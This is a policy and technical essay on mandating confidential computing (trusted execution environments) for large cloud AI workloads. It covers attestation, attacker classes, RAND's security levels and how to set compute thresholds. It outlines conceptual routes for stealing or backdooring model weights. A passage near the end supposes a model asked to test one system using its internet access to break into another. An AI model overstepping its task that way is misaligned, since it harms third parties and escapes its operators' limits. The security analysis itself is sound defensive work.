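# Requiring confidential computing for large AI workloads in the cloud

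## What confidential computing is and why it is proposed for large AI workloads

Confidential computing is a way of running software so that whoever operates the machine cannot read or change the data being processed. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip whose memory and code are inaccessible to the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, also requires the TEE to be "attested", meaning that the hardware can prove to a remote party what it is running. Banks can use the technology to look for fraud across customer records that they are not allowed to show one another. Since 2023 it has also been available on the chips that run large AI models, which raises the question of whether the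 largest AI workloads in the cloud should be required to use it.

### The gap in ordinary encryption

Data on a disk is "at rest", data crossing a network is "in transit", and data that a processor is working on is "in use". Cloud customers routinely encrypt the first two. Data in use is harder to encrypt because a processor ordinarily has to decrypt data before computing with it, which leaves the data unencrypted in the machine's memory while the job runs. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes this as the gap that conventional encryption leaves in the cloud.

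A cloud server's operating system and hypervisor can both read that memory. The hypervisor is the program that lets several customers' virtual machines (software computers) share one physical machine. The provider's administrative tools can also read the memory, as elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, and so can an outsider who breaks into any of these layers. Engineers call the provider's machine and its software together the host.

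More software does not close the gap, because a program that guards memory runs on top of an operating system, which runs on top of firmware, and whoever controls a lower layer can defeat the one above it. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore insists on hardware protection, which has very little beneath it to attack. Homomorphic encryption, a mathematical method of computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid the problem, but the consortium rates its speed as low, compared with "high-medium" for a TEE. It also cannot show, by itself, that the machine performed the right operations.

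### Who is involved, and what they handle

In cloud computing, a provider offers metered computing on demand. The customer specifies a workload, which the Atlantic Council defines as a set of computing tasks, and the provider's machines carry it out. With AI, the customer is usually a developer, the company that builds the model. Users send the finished model their questions and documents. A regulator takes no part in this and mostly has to rely on what the others report. One company can be both provider and developer, as Google is when it develops models on its own cloud. A developer can also work with several providers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft by November 2025, according to elsiejang1. Its models therefore depend on hardware that other companies control.

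The developer most wants to guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training produces the weights by running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting them a little at a time. Inference is the later use of the weights to answer a user. The weights are in memory during both. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, for a small fraction of what training cost.

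Accelerators, chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs, do the heavy arithmetic, while the CPU, the general-purpose processor, mostly directs the work. The size of a job is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024). A run of that size would take one accelerator sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. Ten thousand such accelerators would need about 116 days.

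### What a TEE guarantees

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one that provides some level of assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. A developer might want these assurances when renting a server to run a model that answers patients' medical questions.

Data confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot view data inside the TEE while the job runs, so an administrator who copies the server's memory cannot read the weights or the patients' questions. Data integrity means that those parties cannot add, remove or alter the data, so nobody at the provider can edit the weights to make the model favour a particular drug. Code integrity protects the program in the same way. Without it, someone could swap in a version that answers normally but also sends a copy of every question elsewhere.

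"Unauthorised" here covers other customers' programs, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the provider itself, and anyone with physical access to the hardware. The consortium excludes long, invasive physical attacks on the chip from its scope. It also excludes availability, so a provider can still shut down a job it cannot read. Its stated aim is that reading a TEE should not be "economically or logically viable" for the operator, which falls short of certainty, and it concedes that states may weigh those costs differently.

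The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes how a CPU protects a workload's memory. The chip fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs only to that workload. It computes on the decrypted data inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), then encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. The hardware does not release the key, even to the most privileged software on the machine.

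### Measurement, attestation and the trusted computing base

These protections are worth little if the customer has to take the provider's word that they are in place. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the consortium's executive director, illustrates this with an audience member called Phil. Bursell asks Phil to run a workload in a TEE because he does not trust Phil to leave it alone. Phil says he has done so, but he could be pretending, and Bursell already distrusts him.

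The hardware has to supply the evidence instead. It first takes a measurement of the firmware and software loaded at start-up. This measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. In a step called attestation, the chip then signs a report of its identity and measurements, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier, which can be the customer or a third party, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. The customer hands over the key that decrypts the weights, a step called key release, only if the measurements match. If Phil has altered the program, they won't match and the weights stay encrypted.

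An attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe or free of bugs. A verifier learns little from a match if they do not know what the expected program does.

"Attestation" is also used more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a security guide, describes it as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A rule needs to specify hardware-signed attestation, because a company could answer a clause that only demands "attestation" with a written statement about fairness.

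The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In an ordinary cloud it includes the hardware, the host's operating system and hypervisor, and the customer's own software, so a bug in the hypervisor can expose the weights. Confidential computing removes the host's software, leaving the chip, its firmware and whatever the customer loads into the TEE. But ANSSI warns that cloud providers often supply the early start-up firmware inside a customer's protected machine, and that the attestation report may not cover every layer. A customer can therefore still be trusting the provider without realizing it.

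### From Intel SGX to AI accelerators

Intel introduced SGX (Software Guard Extensions) in 2015. It protected part of a single program, so developers had to split an application into trusted and untrusted parts. SGX also performed poorly on memory-intensive work and did not support GPUs. In 2017, AMD introduced SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization), which instead encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine under its own key. AMD's stronger SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX followed in the early 2020s.

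This second approach produces the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Ordinary software can run in it without changes to its source code. This makes a general requirement at least conceivable, since making every developer restructure its programs around SGX would demand far more.

These products protected CPUs, but if the TEE ends at the CPU, an attacker who can read GPU memory can still take the model's weights, as the Mercatus Center noted in a December 2025 policy comment. Microsoft's researchers had said GPUs needed a new mode that isolates memory and other sensitive state from the host, and a component on the GPU that can produce its own attestations. NVIDIA's engineers wrote in ACM Queue that they began from a feature for protecting decoded video frames, and that their Ampere GPUs had the building blocks for only a "partial confidential compute mode".

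The H100, from the next generation (Hopper), was the first GPU with the full feature. NVIDIA shipped it in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. Later products extend the protection across many chips. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### The proposed requirement

"Secure computing mode" is a policy phrase with no standard definition. Here it means a setting in which a processor or accelerator runs a workload inside a TEE. Engineers use similar terms. A white paper by NVIDIA lists "Confidential Computing Modes", and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, uses "GPU-CC mode". Because the mode is a setting, an operator can own an H100 and leave the protection off. A regulator can therefore learn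 from an inventory of chips whether a data centre could use the protection, but not whether it is doing so.

In its simplest form, the proposal requires any cloud job above a set amount of compute, called a covered workload, to run inside an attested TEE. Compute is an attractive trigger because frontier models cannot do without it. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. It also cites the detectability of large-scale development as a reason to intervene through compute.

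One reason for the rule is to protect model weights and data. In its answer to a UK government call for information, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) describes a "trust gap" between the model's owner and the infrastructure provider. Standard cloud security keeps outsiders out but often leaves weights within reach of the hypervisor and privileged administrators. The owner relies largely on contracts and certificates for protection against those insiders. The consortium exists to promote the technology, so its enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but developers describe the same problem. A 2025 white paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs distinguishes between protecting what users send ("confidential data") and protecting the weights ("confidential model").

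Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, stresses the second use for models with dangerous capabilities. This is the better argument for requiring confidential computing. A thief could use such a model to hurt other people, and because the developer would bear only part of that harm, it has reason to buy too little security. If the only loss from theft were commercial, the developer could decide for itself how much to buy.

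The other reason is that a regulator may want to verify what a very large job is doing. The provider could read the customer's code and data, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, calls that undesirable and suggests that customers instead use TEEs to prove particular facts about a workload while keeping the rest private. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, similarly suggested that mechanisms built into chips could let developers credibly report training runs above a threshold.

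The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a proof of concept by the institute and the start-up Mithril Security, in which a model's custodian lends it to a borrower who runs it on the borrower's own infrastructure. The custodian wants the hardware to prevent the borrower from directly accessing the weights and to ensure that figures on the borrower's computing use are trustworthy. The arrangement serves both purposes of the proposed rule, but it covers only inference.

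The technology behind these two reasons is not equally mature. A developer can already rent a protected GPU and check which software started on it. Methods for proving what data went into a training run, or how much compute it used, are less developed. In 2024 *Governing Through the Cloud* called that area less explored, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found that existing hardware lacked suitable firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, still rates TEE-based verification on accelerators as needing research before governments could depend on it. The two aims also conflict somewhat, because the barrier that keeps a provider from accessing the weights also keeps it from monitoring for misuse.

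The industry is already building confidential computing for AI, which raises the question of why it should be required. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists work under way between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to bring confidential computing to production inference. The same agenda calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. A mandate could speed up the engineering, or it could force companies to rely on systems that are not ready.

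ANSSI's position is harder for supporters to reconcile with a requirement. It advises customers to adopt the technology only where the security gain exceeds the development cost, and it judges confidential computing "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. But it also says the technology provides significant defence in depth, an extra layer that makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Supporters can accept all of this and still want the rule if making attacks harder justifies imposing it on every large job, which depends on whom the rule is supposed to keep out.

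## Deciding what the rule protects and against whom

The drafter has to decide whom the rule should guard against, because a trusted execution environment that is good enough against a curious technician may be useless against the company that made the chip. That decision depends on the rule's purpose. A requirement could serve four aims, each with a different adversary: stopping theft of model weights, keeping users' data private, preventing tampering with a model, and proving to a regulator what a developer ran.

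### Four aims, four adversaries

If the rule is meant to prevent theft of model weights, it should guard against outsiders and the cloud provider's staff. The developer wants its weights to stay secret, so the regulator can treat it as an ally, though some of its employees may not be. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) suggests that the developer of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to prevent even itself from accessing the weights, starting when training begins.

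If the rule is meant to protect privacy, it must treat the developer as a possible threat too. Suppose patients send questions to a medical model. In one design, the provider's server decrypts each question and passes it into the TEE, which protects the weights but lets the provider read everything the patients ask. In another, the patient's device encrypts the question and only the TEE decrypts it. The program in the TEE could still keep a copy, so patients must either trust the developer or have someone inspect the code.

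An attacker may want to tamper with a model rather than copy it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor, a hidden way in, for use in wartime. This would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so here too the developer has reason to underspend on security. A TEE stops outsiders from altering the model while it runs, but does not protect against changes made to the weights beforehand. A verifier can catch those changes by comparing a hash of the weights with one recorded earlier, as long as the hash covers everything that matters. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a bad hashing scheme could give two very different models the same hash.

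If the rule is meant to prove to a regulator what a developer ran, it has to guard against both the developer and the provider. A developer that checks an attestation to protect its weights wants to catch a false one, but it may itself supply a false one to a regulator. The party under audit has physical access to the chips, as Gloria Z points out, and the developer and provider may collude or be the same company. Under an international treaty, the adversary could be a government with intelligence agencies and influence over chip vendors. A domestic regulator usually has to guard only against a company that might under-report, though that company still has long, unsupervised access to its own machines.

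The rule's aim determines who should check the attestation and approve the code inside the TEE. If the aim is to prevent theft, the developer can do both. If it is to protect privacy, the users or someone acting for them must do so, and if it is to provide proof, the regulator or an auditor the regulator trusts must. If a rule demands only that the workload run in a TEE, developers will probably do the checking themselves, which is enough to prevent theft but nearly worthless as proof.

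### The attackers, from weakest to strongest

The weakest attacker is another tenant, a customer whose virtual machine shares the same physical server. The hypervisor normally keeps tenants apart, but a flaw in it can let one break into another's virtual machine. A TEE still protects the victim's memory in that case, leaving the attacker only side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect traces such as timing.

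Engineers designed TEEs to stop a remote intruder with administrator rights on the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker fully controls the storage that holds the encrypted weights and every machine outside the TEE. But an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account may not need to attack the TEE. If the developer keeps its decryption key in the provider's ordinary key service, the intruder can edit the policy that controls who may use the key, then decrypt the weights.

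A provider's employee may have the same rights legitimately and know the system better. The experts interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to prevent theft of frontier models, generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An employee may also be able to reach parts the TEE depends on, such as the key service or the start-up firmware. A TEE is still useful here, but those parts also need protection from the employee.

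Physical access allows further attacks. Memory encryption prevents a technician from reading a memory module after removing it, but someone with the right equipment can tap the connections between chips. Cameras and locked cages deter this in an ordinary data centre, but they do little if the owner is the attacker.

A state can combine all of these methods with bribery, planted employees, tampered equipment and software flaws that nobody else has found. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record understates the threat. elsiejang1 warns that data centres abroad expose American models to local employees, operators and state actors, and a government may be able to compel the employees and operators to cooperate. Anyone drafting a rule that covers foreign cloud regions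 should assume that the local state can get into the building.

The hardest attacker to defend against is a chip vendor under pressure, perhaps from its own government. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys can produce a valid attestation for any program without a chip. The developer would then hand its weights to an impostor. Possible remedies include requiring signatures from several parties and using chips with openly published designs, but these are additions to the TEE, and most are far from ready.

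The table below pairs the attackers with the aims. "Helps" means a correctly configured TEE blocks the attacker's main route. "Only with" introduces something else the TEE needs. The last row adds the developer, who is a suspect under three of the aims.

| Attacker | Theft of weights | Users' privacy | Tampering | Proof to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
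| Remote intruder with administrator rights on the host | Helps | Only with encryption from the user's device into the TEE | Helps | Helps |
| Provider's employee | Only with keys beyond the provider's reach | Only with encryption from the user's device into the TEE | Only with firmware that the customer can check | Only with a verifier outside the provider |
| Someone with physical access | Only with tamper-resistant hardware and guards | Only with tamper-resistant hardware and guards | Only with tamper-resistant hardware and guards | Only with inspection of the machines |
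| State | Only with many other defences | Only with many other defences | Only with supply-chain checks and many other defences | Only with evidence from outside the chip |
| Chip vendor under pressure | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help |
| Developer | Not applicable | Only with code that users or auditors can inspect | Only with outside approval of code and weights | Only with the regulator's review of the code |

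The table's ratings are judgements, and some experts would be harsher. ANSSI's doubts about hostile administrators imply that "Helps" is too generous for a skilled remote intruder. The table still suggests that the case for a requirement is strongest when the threat is intruders or other tenants, and weakest when a state is the suspect and the regulator wants proof.

### RAND's five security levels

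A drafter can specify the attacker's strength using RAND's five security levels (SLs), which classify systems by the kind of operation they can probably withstand.

| Level | Operations it should thwart | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals, and capable groups with only a passing interest in the target |
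| SL3 | Cybercrime and insider threats | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority the attacker gives the target. The leading states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year but reserve SL5-type operations for a few targets.

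To build the scale, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it stops becomes feasible. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, qualified by "when available", alongside measures such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave and four independent layers of security.

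This placement makes it harder to justify the rule as protection against criminals or disgruntled employees, because SL3 covers both and RAND does not ask for confidential computing there. Under RAND's scheme, the requirement makes sense when the adversary is a state. However, much of SL3 consists of controls that a developer applies to its own staff and systems, and these don't remove a cloud administrator's access to memory. A drafter could reasonably ask for confidential computing in the cloud at a lower security level than RAND does, but would need to argue for that separately.

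RAND also describes its benchmarks as informational, not as a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 operation. The study covers only theft, not tampering or the misuse of legitimate access, so a rule that copies SL4 word for word addresses only one of the four aims.

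### The three requirements for confidential computing at SL4

RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing at SL4, which elsiejang1 describes. The TEE must include protections against physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stored only there. The TEE must also run only prespecified, audited and signed code, which decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response.

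Physical protection was the hardest requirement to meet in 2024. RAND noted that year that GPU implementations lacked it, citing NVIDIA's documentation for the H100. The leading confidential GPU could not have satisfied a rule that adopted the SL4 wording then. A drafter today has to find out whether newer hardware meets the requirement, or decide that guards and locked racks can substitute for it.

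The condition on keys is stricter than ordinary key release, in which the key starts out with the customer. If the key never exists outside the TEE, an intruder cannot obtain it by editing a policy or bribing whoever runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively rules out keeping the key with the provider, or even on a separate machine that the developer owns. Keeping the key only inside the TEE is difficult to engineer. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when the machine shuts down. One workaround is a TEE that never shuts down, but this creates other complications.

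To prevent leaks, the condition on code bars the approved program from outputting the weights, the key or any intermediate values from the calculation. Someone has to audit the program to confirm that it complies, because a signature shows only who approved it. Read literally, the condition also excludes training, because a training run is meant to output weights. A rule that covers training needs different wording, perhaps allowing weights to leave the TEE only if they are encrypted for another attested TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention training inside a TEE and encrypting the weights there for later use, but their paper does not describe the design.

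### What RAND has said since 2024

In mid-2024, RAND reported "overwhelming agreement" among its experts on only two subjects, confidential computing and the importance of sound basic security infrastructure. RAND called correct use of confidential computing a major improvement that was feasible in the near term, but described the technology as nascent and not ready for production. Companies have deployed more of it since then.

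RAND returned to the question in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), written with Irregular and others, in which experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities. It did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that combines importance with the effort involved and how much others are already doing. The cost-effectiveness ranking bears more directly on whether to require confidential computing for every large job, though supporters of a mandate tend to cite the importance ranking. Only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, and seven more assessed how difficult each priority would be. The agenda also reports that current efforts focus mainly on inference, although training exposes equally sensitive material.

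Nevo, the first author of the 2024 study, has since written that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a high-priority operation by a highly capable state. Nevo's proposed remedy includes research on confidential computing and on physical and side-channel attacks, vetted staff, software audits, and new government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. A legal requirement to switch on a chip's secure mode would provide only a small part of this.

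RAND generally recommends completing one security level before spending heavily on the next, although it allows work on slow, advanced measures to start early. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was one person's guess and may be out of date, but if it is roughly right, an attacker facing a well-built TEE could often find an easier way in. That is a good reason to pair the requirement with basic security rules, but a weaker reason to delay it, since TEE hardware and software take years to develop.

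### What a TEE does not stop

Even a TEE that works perfectly can be attacked in several ways. The approved program might have a flaw in the code that reads incoming data, which lets an attacker run commands inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could exploit such a flaw even after developers fix it. If the key service still accepts the old version of the program, the attacker can start that version and break in through the flaw.

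The approved program may also send data out by design. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in an Amazon TEE and verifies the attestation. The assistant sends its prompts to Claude over the internet, so Anthropic receives the user's data even though the hardware and software are working as intended.

A thief can steal much of a model's value through its normal interface. In distillation, the thief asks the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because it encrypts the answers and delivers them to the thief as it would to any customer. RAND instead recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make. The hardware limits on output at SL4 address the separate risk of someone sending out the weights themselves through the same channel. Frontier weights can take up terabytes, and sending out a single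 terabyte at one megabyte per second takes more than eleven days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

The TEE also protects only what is in it, so an unencrypted backup of the weights on another server is as easy to steal as before. Knowledge of how to build the model is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that valuable techniques are spread across documents, code and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

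A legitimate customer can misuse a model just as easily inside a TEE as outside it. In either case, the model can help with a cyberattack unless the developer has put safeguards in the program. Since the provider can no longer check conversations for abuse, a rule that protects privacy may have to require some monitoring inside the TEE.

Finally, a TEE keeps the host out of the workload but does not by itself limit what the model can connect to. A model allowed to browse the web, send messages or run code can do harm through those connections even when every attestation is correct. For example, a model asked to test the security of one system could use its internet access to break into another. Preventing that kind of harm depends on limiting the model's connections.

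## Setting the compute threshold

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule applies. Governments have so far used such thresholds mostly to require reporting and testing, and a developer that discovers late that it has crossed one can still file the report. But securing a model late does not recover weights that have already been stolen. A security requirement should therefore depend on something a developer can determine before training starts.

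*California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on frontier AI developers, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are also useful for setting a compute threshold, though no single quantity does well on all three.

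### What the rule could measure

Most existing rules set their thresholds by the total FLOP used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) favours this measure partly because a developer can estimate it in advance and others can check it afterwards. But a cloud provider sees only the work done on its own machines, so checking the total may require records from several companies.

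A rule could instead count the FLOP of one job. The provider can estimate this from how many chips the customer used and for how long, without knowing the model's history. But the customer decides what counts as one job, so it can stop a training run, save the weights and resume the next day under a new job number.

The peak speed of a cluster, a group of connected chips, is easier to establish. The owner knows it before any customer uses the cluster, and an inspector can check it by counting chips. However, a fast cluster might be forecasting the weather or running thousands of unrelated small jobs rather than one large AI workload.

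The cloud provider bills by the accelerator-hour, so it already keeps the records. An accelerator-hour is one chip rented for one hour, whatever the chip did. A threshold set in accelerator-hours would need a conversion for each type of chip, since a new chip can do as much computation in an hour as an old one does in many.

Capability tests avoid these proxies by measuring what the model can do. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a bill that takes this approach, introduced by Senator Mark Warner in July 2026. The bill would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. But testing requires a model, so the weights exist before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

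| Quantity | Who can measure it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP of a model | The developer; an auditor with records from every provider | Estimate before training, total afterwards | No single provider may see the whole |
| FLOP of one job | The provider roughly, the developer more exactly | Estimate at booking, total at the end | The customer can divide the job |
| Peak speed of a cluster | The owner or an inspector | Before any job starts | Reveals nothing about the job |
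| Accelerator-hours | The provider, from its billing records | At booking and as the hours build up | Varies with chip type and how busy the chip is |
| Capability tests | The developer or outside testers with access | Once there is a model to test | Too late to protect the training run |

Some laws also set a minimum training cost. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if the computing cost more than $100 million. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* required developers to calculate this cost using the average market price of cloud compute when training began. This spares small organisations, but it makes coverage depend on a price that changes. A run that takes 69 million GPU-hours costs about $139 million at $2 an hour and $97 million at $1.40, so a fall in rental prices could exempt the same model.

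### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, let developers count in either of two ways. The first uses the design of the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

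This approximation suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth as much. A rule that includes the formula should count only the parameters active on each token, or it will overstate the compute used to train these models.

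The other method uses the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. The Commission gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the training uses roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

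A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (close to the H100's figure), performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% utilisation. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10^26 FLOP in about 289 days. The 116 days given earlier for 10^26 FLOP assumed that each chip sustained 10^15 FLOP per second, which is 100% utilisation for these GPUs.

Modest changes in the assumptions move these dates by weeks or months:

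| Peak per GPU (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 30% | 39 | 386 |
| 10^15 | 40% | 29 | 289 |
| 10^15 | 50% | 23 | 231 |
| 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 14 | 145 |

The last row shows the effect of number format. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles at 8 bits. The model still needs the same number of operations, but the cluster can finish them in about half the time, though the real gain is usually smaller because not every part of the job speeds up. Using the 16-bit peak in the formula for an 8-bit run, at the same utilisation, gives about half the true total.

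The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, to avoid arguments about weighting. A rule could give 8-bit operations less weight because each contributes slightly less to the model, but someone would have to negotiate the weights and revise them for every new format. Equal counting is cruder but much easier to audit. California's wording, "integer or floating-point operations", also covers a developer that trains with integers, which a law that mentions only floating-point operations might not.

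Number format matters more for a threshold on clusters, which depends only on peak speed. A limit of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to 100,000 of these GPUs at 16 bits but only 50,000 at 8 bits. Vendors also advertise higher peak speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications. A drafter has to specify the number format and whether peak speeds that assume sparsity count.

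The provider seldom knows the customer's utilisation, but it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. At 100% utilisation, a 16-bit run would need nearly 28 million hours on these GPUs to reach 10^26 FLOP, and an 8-bit run about 14 million. A customer who has rented less than 14 million hours across all providers cannot have reached the threshold on such chips. At 40% utilisation, a 16-bit run would need about 69 million hours, so this calculation rules out small customers but is little help in judging those who have rented between 14 million and 69 million hours.

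Developers are also somewhat uncertain about how much compute they use. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's line of 10^25, could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. That margin is tolerable for a notification, but for a security duty it would be more sensible to apply the rule whenever the top of the error range crosses the line, because the developer can drop an unnecessary precaution later but can't recover stolen weights.

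### Why a threshold on job size misses inference

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but using it may take only a few. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one terabyte when stored at 8 bits each. A single server with eight 192-gigabyte GPUs has about 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory, so it can run a complete copy of the model.

Suppose the rule applies to any job above 10^25 FLOP. At the speeds used above, the eight-GPU server performs 3.2 × 10^15 operations per second and would take about 99 years to reach that threshold. The rule would never cover it, yet anyone who could read its memory would obtain the same weights that the 10,000-GPU cluster took most of a year to produce. A thief needs to get into only one such server, and a developer may have thousands of them in many data centres.

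Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold low enough to cover a server that performs about 10^23 operations in a year would also cover a great many jobs with no connection to frontier models. An inference service also has no natural end, so its total compute depends on whether the regulator counts by the day, month or year.

The duty has to follow the model instead. A model's training compute determines once whether it is covered. If it is, every machine that decrypts its weights must from then on run in a secure computing mode, however small the job. The EU already takes a similar approach. The European Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run (the main stage of training, on a very large body of data) and continuing through its development and use, and the AI Act calls for adequate cybersecurity throughout.

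This also makes enforcement easier. With key release, a developer can refuse to send the decryption key to any machine that fails attestation, so nobody has to measure the compute of each inference job. But the rule then covers even a bank running a licensed copy of a covered model on one rented server, because the bank holds the same weights as the developer.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation and split jobs

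Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The fine-tuned model keeps nearly everything that made the original worth stealing, but fine-tuning can take very little compute. At the speeds used above, an eight-GPU server performs 10^21 operations, one hundred-thousandth of 10^26, in under four days.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a modification that large would take the example cluster nearly ten days. This test is reasonable for deciding who has to write the documentation, but it would be a poor way to decide who has to protect the weights. Every fine-tuned, compressed or merged copy of a covered model should count as covered for that purpose, even if making it took hardly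 any compute.

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of compute months after the main training run, enough to push a model over the threshold. In this stage, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it crosses 10^26 only in the second stage, when the weights may already have been on ordinary servers for months. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the total. A security rule should do the same and apply to the planned total, so that the developer cannot wait until the last stage to start protecting the model.

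The Commission's guidelines are also fairly specific about which compute counts. If a developer generates 100 training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, the developer counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, training the separate models that score attempts, and calculations repeated to save memory. Because those repeated calculations can be left out, a provider's hardware readings may legitimately exceed the developer's count.

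Distillation is harder to handle. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, though it can also be used to steal from a model. The developer must count the compute used to generate private training data with the large parent model, but the Commission lets it leave out the compute used to train the parent. A small model counted at 10^24 FLOP may therefore have been distilled from one counted at 10^26 FLOP and have some of its dangerous capabilities.

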